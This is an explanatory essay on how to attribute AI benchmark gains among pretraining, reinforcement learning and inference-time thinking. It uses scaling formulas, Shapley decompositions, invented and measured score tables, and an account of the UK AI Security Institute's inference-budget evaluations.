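# Separating inference-time compute gains from base-model gains in AI capability forecasting

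## How pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time each raise a score

AI capability forecasting means estimating what future AI models will be able to do, and when. Forecasters rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of grading the results, and they extend the trend in the scores of successive models. A score can rise because the developer trained a bigger model on more text, gave the model more practice on problems with checkable answers, or let it use more computation on each question. Separating inference-time gains from base-model gains means working out how much of an improvement comes from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses on a task, and how much comes from the training that produced the model.

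Pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time tend to change together. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra also differed from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, it used per task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both models at their maximum settings in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra scored 2 points higher on an index of coding tasks with a third of the tokens. On the firm's broader Intelligence Index, the two models tied at 61, with Astra using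 about 10% fewer tokens. The tied scores alone don't show this change in efficiency, and none of these figures shows whether pretraining or reinforcement learning produced it.

### The two stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer feeds it a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. The size of the remaining error is the loss, and it falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, start from the best-known formula for this, the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022:

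L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that scaling cannot remove. Researchers fit the other constants to a set of training runs. Increasing N or D shrinks only its own fraction, so a developer does best to grow both at similar rates. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter.

That formula doesn't include benchmark scores, but average accuracy on a task tends to follow the loss along an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat while the model is too weak for the task, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Pretraining raises scores on many tasks at once by moving the model along this curve.

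Pretraining produces the base model, and all training after that is post-training. Part of post-training is imitation, in which the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests suit RL particularly well because a computer can easily grade enormous numbers of attempts.

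RL of this kind works largely through the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI made the method famous in September 2024 with its o1 model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes how o1 learned through RL to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch to another approach when one was failing. All of these use tokens. RL can therefore raise a score both by improving the answers a model gives at a fixed length and by making extra length more useful. These two effects are hard to separate, which causes much of the difficulty in attributing a gain.

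### Longer chains and more attempts

A standard model produces its output one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network, so thinking for longer uses more computation. This use of inference compute is serial because each step builds on the text before it. Developers usually offer it as a setting for reasoning effort. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lists five levels for the model, from low to max.

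The effort setting affects a model's score and affects its cost even more. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 at max effort, a score that reflects both the model and its budget. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model produced 275 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and that the average task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), judged the same model strong at high effort and less effective at medium and low.

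Inference compute can be used in parallel by making several attempts at the same task and choosing one answer. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's reinforcement learning, averaged 12% with single attempts.

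Evaluators often describe repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that a model solves one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. For a whole benchmark the evaluator has to apply the formula to each problem and average afterwards. Take two problems, one that the model solves half the time and one that it never solves. The average success rate is 25%, and putting 25% into the formula with k = 10 gives 94%. The true figure is 50%, since no number of attempts helps with the second problem. Roberts and colleagues build their model of repeated sampling around this correction.

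pass@k also assumes a perfect checker to identify the correct attempt, which exists for some programming and mathematics tasks and hardly anywhere else. OpenAI faced this problem when it entered a model derived from o1 under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. The model produced many candidate programs. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average, while a selection procedure that included test cases and a learned score earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the contest's grader did the checking, and the model scored 362 points with the same parameters, above the threshold for a gold medal.

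### What training and answering cost

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. A forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into a prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That gives two approximations, which Roberts and colleagues use and which are standard in the field:

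training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Many current models send each token through only some of their parameters, and N then has to mean the active ones.

Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 operations per token, or 1.2 × 10^25 in total. Generating an answer of 10,000 tokens, most of it chain of thought, takes 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^15 in total. About six billion such answers use as much compute as the training run. A service that delivered 100 million of them a day would reach that total in two months. If the model makes 64 attempts at every question, it reaches the same total after 94 million questions.

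The number of parameters cancels when one formula is divided by the other, so the result is the same for a model of any size. Inference has used more compute than pretraining once the model has processed more than 3D tokens, three times as many as it trained on. In this case, that is 60 trillion tokens.

RL fits less neatly, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, so RL training includes a good deal of inference. *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, works through several cases. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, the RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 460 million tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the total is about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining.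 Phi-4-reasoning had first learned from reasoning chains written by another model, which may explain why it needed so little RL. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with scores close to o1's, the estimate was 6 × 10^23 operations, about 20% of pretraining compute. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15,000, so knowing that a developer used RL does not tell us how much compute went into it.

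The factor of 2 for inference covers only the pass through the parameters. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* therefore treats compute per token as proportional to model size only for short contexts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) counts attention separately, for both the prompt and the output. The effect of context length varies by model. In September 2026 measurements in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the delay before the first token of an answer grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to it for Claude 5.

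The number of parameters a model stores does not determine how much compute it uses per token. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies models that send each token through the same layers several times, and one of them uses exactly as much inference compute per token as a conventional model that stores 2.7 times as many parameters. Token counts are therefore only a proxy for compute when the models differ. GPT-6 Astra used 10% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for it, and the average task cost 75% more. We can't tell whether compute per task rose or fell without knowing how many active parameters the models have.

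### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of score against compute nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal distance stands for multiplication by the same factor: 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = a + b × log10(compute)

and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase buys. Every equal step in score costs the same multiple of compute, and hence an ever larger amount of it.

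Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 20% to 80% on a logarithmic axis as compute grows a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, so each 10-point gain requires about 2.15 times as much compute as the one before. Going from 20% to 30% raises compute from 1 unit to 2.15, while going from 70% to 80% raises it from 46 units to 100. The last 10 points therefore take about 46 times as much extra compute as the first 10. On a linear axis, the same data would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, since no score exceeds 100%, and what looks straight is generally the middle of an S-curve.

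OpenAI brought this chart format to wide attention with o1. It published two charts side by side, both plotting o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows the compute used for RL training, and the other shows the compute o1 used to think at test time. Accuracy rises steadily on both.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, but a later version included relative ones. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) reads the slopes from that version. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% on the training chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. Raising accuracy by ten points therefore takes about four times as much RL compute, or a little over twice as much inference compute.

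OpenAI's two charts for o1 fall well short of a full account of where its ability came from, because neither includes pretraining. Epoch AI makes the same point about a similar OpenAI chart for o1's successor, o3. On that chart, the earliest version of o1 has a ten-thousandth of o3's training compute but still scores around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. The o1 announcement also gives no token counts for the points on the training chart. If the chains of thought grew longer as RL went on, some of the rise on that chart came from longer thinking.

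### Why the split matters to a forecaster

The costs of quadrupling RL compute and doubling thinking time are not directly comparable, because a developer pays for RL once, while it or its customers pay for thinking on every task. In the worked case above, the model gives 60 billion answers over its life, so each answer's share of the training compute is 0.2 × 10^15 operations, and generating the answer takes another 2 × 10^15. Doubling the training compute without enlarging the model therefore raises the total per answer by about 9%, while doubling the length of the answers raises it by about 91%. For a model that few people use, doubling the training compute raises the total more than doubling the length of the answers does.

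The difference also affects how quickly a new capability spreads. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if a capability needs 100 times the inference compute, the same stock of chips can apply it to only 1% as many tasks. But a user can spend 1,000 times the usual compute on one hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on the rest, whereas a larger pretrained model uses more compute on every task. A high score achieved with a large inference budget may therefore reflect a capability that only a few people can afford so far.

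Developers take inference into account when they choose how to pretrain, which makes the gains harder to separate. A smaller model trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends is cheaper to run. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts at about 1,200 times the Chinchilla-optimal number. Roberts and colleagues studied how the best design changes when the model will also make repeated attempts. Under a fixed inference budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts, and in fits to 106 small models the optimum moved far towards small, heavily trained ones. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so applying the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Training and inference can also substitute for each other only over a limited range,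 which Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts at often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

RL compute could at first grow very fast for very little money because it started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase raises total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI expected RL compute, which was then growing tenfold every few months, to slow to the growth rate of overall training compute, around fourfold a year, at about that point. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point.

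Pretraining has a different constraint, the supply of good text, and Ord thought in 2025 that its growth had already slowed. Astra's record training run a year later shows that training as a whole was still growing, but the total doesn't show how much of the run was pretraining. Inference depends on how many chips are available to serve users and how much those users will pay. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. In May, it had estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Longer thinking uses chips that could otherwise serve more users. A forecaster who extends a single trend line through past scores assumes, usually without meaning to, that pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time will keep contributing in the same proportions.

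The split also matters to regulators, because most laws that use compute to identify powerful models count only training compute. The model in the worked case was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 whether it uses a hundred tokens or a million to answer a question.

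## Deciding what an attribution should measure

Saying that longer thinking caused part of an improvement means that the score would have been lower without it. An attribution is a set of such counterfactuals, each giving the score if only one cause had changed. These counterfactuals can conflict even when we know every score exactly. In an invented example, an old model and its successor are tested on the same benchmark under two token budgets, which limit how many tokens a model may use on one task.

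| | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 50 | 80 |

The developer published the old model's score at 5,000 tokens and the new model's at 50,000, so the public sees a gain of 40 points. Raising the budget first takes the old model from 40 to 55, which credits 15 points to the budget and the other 25 to the new model. Changing the model first takes the score from 40 to 50, which credits 10 points to the model and the other 30 to the budget. The budget's share of the gain is therefore three-eighths or three-quarters, depending on which change is counted first.

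The two answers differ by the interaction, the part of a gain that appears only when both changes are present:

interaction = 80 − 55 − 50 + 40 = 15

The larger budget alone adds 15 points to the starting score, and the new model alone adds 10. Together they add 40. The remaining 15 points appear only when both changes are made, so an attribution that adds the changes one at a time credits those points to whichever change comes second.

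A common remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives the budget (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points and the model (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that it appeals to economists because it is the only method whose contributions add up to the total, don't depend on the order, are zero for a factor that never matters, and scale with the outcome. The paper's worked example splits a term that needs two inputs equally between them. Here, likewise, the budget gets its own 15 points plus half of the 15-point interaction, and the model gets its own 10 plus the other half. But the equal split is a convention. Nothing in the four scores shows that half of the interaction belongs to the budget, and an analyst who publishes only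 the averages hides the interaction.

AI researchers were using Shapley averages before reasoning models existed, and the results depended heavily on which models they compared. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 24.9% of the improvement between one pair of image classifiers to better algorithms, and 70.6% between another pair. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the shares differ widely even when the later model is the same. Larger parameter counts explain 40.8% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2018 transformer (the design behind today's language models), but 79.3% of the improvement from a 2016 network to that same transformer. Each share describes one pair of models, so a forecaster needs further argument before applying it to the next pair.

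### Three factors and eight cells

"The model" in the example combines pretraining and reinforcement learning. Separating them gives three factors with two settings each, so there are eight cells. The four scores from the first table are unchanged, and the other four are again invented.

| Pretraining | RL | Token budget | Score | Can outsiders measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5,000 | 40 | Yes |
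| Old | Old | 50,000 | 55 | Yes |
| New | Old | 5,000 | 46 | No |
| New | Old | 50,000 | 61 | No |
| Old | New | 5,000 | 43 | No |
| Old | New | 50,000 | 70 | No |
| New | New | 5,000 | 50 | Yes |
| New | New | 50,000 | 80 | Yes |

There are now six orders in which to make the changes. RL earns 3 points in the two orders where it comes first, 4 when it follows pretraining alone, 15 when it follows the budget alone, and 19 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is

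(1/3 × 3) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 15) + (1/3 × 19) = 10.5

The same calculation gives pretraining 7.5 points and the budget 22. The budget's share fell from 22.5 only because we now count the model as two factors. Audoly and colleagues recommend an extension, due to Guillermo Owen, that treats related factors as a group. Here that means averaging only over the four orders in which pretraining and RL are next to each other. The budget then keeps its 22.5 points, while RL gets 10.25 and pretraining 7.25.

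Outsiders can fill in only half of this table, because developers release finished models and nobody else can apply the old RL recipe to the new pretrained network or the new recipe to the old one. Researchers who train their own small models can fill in all of it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers a grid of pretraining and RL amounts for chess models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. When each model had one attempt at a puzzle, RL consistently improved the score. With 16 attempts, the gains from RL were smaller, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. So even with a complete table, the attribution also depends on the number of attempts.

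*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) examines a different problem, the scaffolding (instructions and software) that turns a language model into an agent. Five components, each present or absent, give only 32 combinations, so the study ran them all and computed exact Shapley values. The pattern of interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Adding components one at a time and keeping whatever helped did not reliably find the best combination.

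### Cells that are hard to define

If the old model had no reinforcement learning (RL), the table needs a score for a model without RL at 50,000 tokens, and it isn't clear what that score would mean. Such a model may finish its answer after a few hundred tokens, in which case raising the limit changes nothing. The evaluator can make it continue, or take many short attempts and choose among them, but these are different counterfactuals with different scores.

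Making a model keep reasoning after it stops doesn't work very well. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model tuned to follow instructions, by appending a sentence telling it to wait and continue thinking whenever it stopped. Its scores rose modestly on two mathematics contests and fell on FrontierScience, a science benchmark. After the first few rounds the final answer rarely changed, and with many rounds the text became highly repetitive. A low score in this cell could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompting was bad. If RL is what makes the extra tokens useful, most of the gain comes from the interaction between RL and the tokens, and there is no good answer to how much the tokens would have produced alone.

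RL can also make long thinking less useful. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with a cap on the length of each attempt, and gave no reward to attempts that reached the cap without an answer. They call their starting point the base model, but it already thinks at length before answering. One of their runs, with Qwen3.5-4B and a cap of 8,000 tokens, provides measured scores for the two-by-two table, given as average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

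| | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| After RL | 50.4 | 56.5 |

RL added about 41 points at the small budget and subtracted about 22 at the large one. The Shapley value for RL is a gain of a little over 9 points, which describes neither effect well. The interaction is −63.5 points, larger in magnitude than the total change of 47.3.

The pre-RL score of 9.2 at 8,000 tokens largely measures whether the model finished in time, because 95% of its answers ran into the limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the pre-RL model's thinking at 4,000 tokens and made it answer at once, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME and by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Attributing the whole gain to RL therefore gives it credit for something that a short prompt can partly achieve.

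"The same budget" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same token limit or the same number of tokens used. Under a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting model used about 27,000 per AIME answer, while the models trained with the 8,000 cap used about 6,000. Comparing models under the same limit is appropriate for measuring what each can do when it has room, but comparing their efficiency requires equal token use or equal cost.

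### Which unit to divide

Developers report gains in percentage points, which distort the shares near the top of a benchmark. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 200 questions correctly. A larger budget adds 20, a new model adds 40, and both together add 60, so the budget's share is one third and there is no interaction. If the test had only the 100 easiest questions, and the models always solved easier questions first, the old model would score 60, or 80 with the larger budget, and the new model would score 100 with either budget. The budget would add 20 points if it came first and nothing if it came second, for an average of 10, while the model would average 30. The budget's share would fall to a quarter and an interaction of −20 would appear, only because scores can't exceed 100.

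Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, stretch the scale near both ends. A rise from 50% to 88% and a rise from 88% to 98% each add about two units. In the first invented example, the budget's Shapley share is 56% in either unit, because scores between 40 and 80 are in the middle of the scale. The choice of unit matters much more for scores above 90%. But there is no special reason to treat log-odds as the true scale of ability, and a different stretching would give different shares.

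Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revive a point that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978: rescaling the measurements can remove any interaction in which the lines don't cross. In one of their examples, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes on a 100 km journey, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14, so equal steps in speed are unequal steps in time. In the invented table, the new model is ahead at both budgets and the larger budget helps both models, so the interaction of 15 points disappears on any scale that counts the step from 40 to 50 as equal to the step from 55 to 80. But no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can remove the crossing that Zavidnyi and colleagues found, where RL helped at one budget and hurt at the other.

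Effects that multiply never have unique shares in points. Say a larger budget doubles a score of 10 and a new model triples it, so that both together raise it to 60. The budget is worth 10 of the 50 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. In general, if the budget multiplies a starting score S by b and the model multiplies it by m, then

gain = S(b − 1) + S(m − 1) + S(b − 1)(m − 1)

and the last term, here 20 points, belongs to both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the budget's share becomes log 2 / log 6, or 39%, in either order. That is a share of the growth in the logarithm, however, and calling it "39% of the points" would be a mistake.

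Time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes at a stated rate such as 50%, suits attribution on a log scale because analysts usually count it in doublings. If longer thinking doubles the horizon and a new model quadruples it, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours, with one doubling attributed to longer thinking and two to the new model. Measured in hours, longer thinking would get 1 of the 7 added hours if it were counted before the new model and 4 if it were counted after.

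A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute, and researchers have also applied it to reasoning models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The dependence on C matters in practice. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. Analysts also cannot safely multiply separate estimates, because the individual improvements tested in the paper implied a combined factor of 21.7 but together produced 7.9. The trend depends on the baseline too, since progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and be zero relative to another.

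An analyst can instead fix the score and compare the cost per task of reaching it. Suppose scores in the first table rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget. The old model then needs 50,000 tokens to score 55, and the new one needs about 7,300, which is 6.8 times fewer. At a score of 50 the saving is only 4.6-fold, so the reader needs to know which score the analyst fixed. If the new model costs 2.5 times as much per token, as GPT-6 Astra did relative to its predecessor, the 6.8-fold saving in tokens becomes a 2.7-fold saving in money.

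### Where the base model ends

The habits that people associate with RL often start earlier, although the table also assumes that pretraining stops at some point and RL takes over. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with RL to make R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. Before any RL, it produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the "wait" habit back through one model's pretraining and a later stage called mid-training. It also cites opposing work, including a report that self-verification emerges during RL in models with around a trillion parameters.

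Mid-training is continued training on a smaller, selected body of text, often rich in worked solutions, between pretraining and RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training, with the same total compute. RL expanded what the models could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the models' ability. Analysts will credit the gains from mid-training to pretraining if they count it as part of the base model, and to the later stages if they count it as post-training.

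Some training methods remove the boundary between pretraining and RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some forms of RL are equivalent to fitting the model to its own successful answers with the same kind of loss that pretraining uses. Its training system can mix ordinary text, worked solutions and the model's own attempts in changing proportions. On reasoning puzzles, a 124-million-parameter model trained this way was more accurate than one trained in separate stages with the same total compute. A run that mixes these sources from early on may have no checkpoint that counts as a base model.

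Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, makes gains harder to attribute. Developers can train this year's model on reasoning chains from last year's. The improvement that comes from the older model's RL, and from the inference compute it used to write the chains, then counts as a gain from pretraining or fine-tuning. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that damage to long thinking could also occur without RL, and that the kind of data explained more than the training stage did. Fine-tuning on correct answers whose reasoning they had cut off at about 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens by 38.4 points, while fine-tuning on answers that were naturally that short raised it by 4.3 points.

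It is practical to name the checkpoint used as the baseline and say what went into it. "Gain over the base model" could mean several things, so a clumsier phrase like "gain over the model before RL, after mid-training on reasoning text" is easier for other people to interpret.

### What public comparisons leave open

The public data therefore don't determine how much each factor contributed, which is a serious objection to attributions based on released models. In the eight-cell table, swapping the hidden scores so that pretraining and RL change places leaves all four public scores the same, but pretraining now gets 10.5 points and RL 7.5. The public scores are also compatible with either pretraining or RL having contributed nothing. More precise measurements of the released models would not help, because the missing scores are for models that nobody outside the company can run. If the developer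 also changed the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts between the two releases, even the public half of the table is incomplete.

A second part of the objection is that the shares can change over time. A gain that depends on long thinking in one generation may not depend on it in the next, since a developer can train the new model on the best of the old model's long answers. Inference could therefore account for a large share of the gain in an ability today, and training for a large share a year later. Forecasters who apply one generation's shares to later generations assume that this transfer won't happen, or will happen at a constant rate.

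I think the objection rules out most precise claims about how much of a commercial model's gain came from RL or pretraining, but we can still answer several less ambitious questions. A matched-budget comparison, with both models at the same inference compute or cost per task, shows whether the new model is better and by how much. Testing at several budgets shows whether the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses. The four public cells also limit how the gain can be split between budget and model. In the invented example, the budget accounts for between 15 and 30 points and the model for between 10 and 25, whatever weights we give the two orders. Anyone can also measure how much cheaper it has become to reach a fixed score. Where developers publish checkpoints from before and after RL, as some makers of open-weight models do, outsiders can fill in more of the table.

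### Choosing a target

Which cells to compare depends on the decision. A forecaster often wants to know what happens if one input stops growing. Had the budget stayed at 5,000 tokens, the new model would have scored 50, so 30 of the 40 points gained depended on the larger budget. Answering this question requires changing the model first and then the budget, so the Shapley average of 22.5 points is wrong here. To project further ahead, the forecaster needs the effect of each tenfold increase in budget on each model (15 points for the old one and 30 for the new), preferably also in log-odds or doublings of time horizon, with the interaction as a separate term.

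A safety evaluator can mostly ignore the old model, but needs to know how far the new one gets with the largest budget a determined user could afford, which may be well beyond 50,000 tokens. The danger is stopping the measurement at too small a budget, and dividing the gain into shares does not prevent that.

Buyers should start from the reliability they need and compare the cost per completed task, on tasks like their own. If a score of 55 is good enough, they don't need the new model's 80, but cutting token use from 50,000 to 7,300 still saves them money unless the price per token has risen about sevenfold or more.

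A rule based on training compute works to the extent that models below the threshold can't match larger ones by using more inference compute, so a regulator needs to compare the smaller model at a large inference budget with the larger model at a small one. In the example, the old model scores 55 with 50,000 tokens and the new model scores 50 with 5,000, so a threshold that covered only the new model would miss the higher score.

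## Measuring each model across a range of inference budgets

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute that the evaluator allowed. Each score in a comparison of two models at two budgets is one point on such a curve. With a curve for each model, an evaluator can compare the models at any budget that both curves cover.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, plotted scores against inference budget for seven benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that raising budgets above the usual levels added about 12 points to the average score on two benchmarks and almost nothing on some others.

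### From attempts to a curve

The evaluator first fixes the prompts, tools and scaffold, so that only the budget varies. The token cap should be well above the usual one, because nobody knows in advance at what budget a new model will stop improving. The model then attempts each task several times, since a single success may be luck, and the evaluator records how many tokens each attempt used before first reaching a correct answer.

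Those records are enough to draw the whole curve. For attempt i, let s_i be the best score it reached and κ_i the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Its score at a budget of t tokens is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 40,000, 300,000 and 2 million tokens, and fails twice. The curve is then at 20% for a budget of 100,000 tokens, 40% for 1 million and 60% for 10 million.

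Estimating performance at small budgets from long runs saves a lot of money, but it assumes the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. The research organisation METR (2026) points out that a person with a day to spend on a problem chooses a different strategy from a person with a week. Ideally, evaluators would tell agents their budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes. A model that expects to have 10 million tokens may explore for a long time before it answers, which would make its curve too low at small budgets and too steep after that. Separate runs at each budget avoid this problem but cost more.

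The last step is to check whether the curve is still rising at the cap, because if it is, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measured the growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted it into points per tenfold increase:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. A model that goes from 60% to 63% over the last doubling of the budget gains about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treated a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points over the last doubling, as a plateau. On a small benchmark, one attempt can decide whether a model counts as having plateaued. Their FrontierMath set had 12 tasks, with five attempts at each task per condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the curve and brings g_cap to 5.5.

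An evaluator with limited money also needs a way to choose the cap. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposes using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying solutions, but a safety evaluator has to test larger budgets too. Individual runs at AISI's cap of 50 million tokens were affordable, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Most of the expense comes from repeating them over many tasks.

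### Seven benchmarks under one procedure

McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six models on five benchmarks. TerminalBench tests command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, and FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains specialist questions from many fields. HealthBench tests clinical reasoning, and a language model grades the answers against physicians' criteria.

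The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 short challenges, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated company network where evaluators count how many of 32 steps a model completes. These runs followed a similar procedure but included different models.

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of almost 24,000 attempts. Reasoning effort stayed high throughout, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. The curves therefore show the effect of letting a model work for longer, not of changing its effort setting.

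Attempts this long run into the limit on how much text a model can read at once, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (context compaction). Models could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. A separate language model ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

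Half of the attempts ran without feedback, so each submission returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. The other half ran with oracle feedback, which showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A correct answer ended the attempt.

For each main benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the largest published budget with the score at their own cap. The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

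| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

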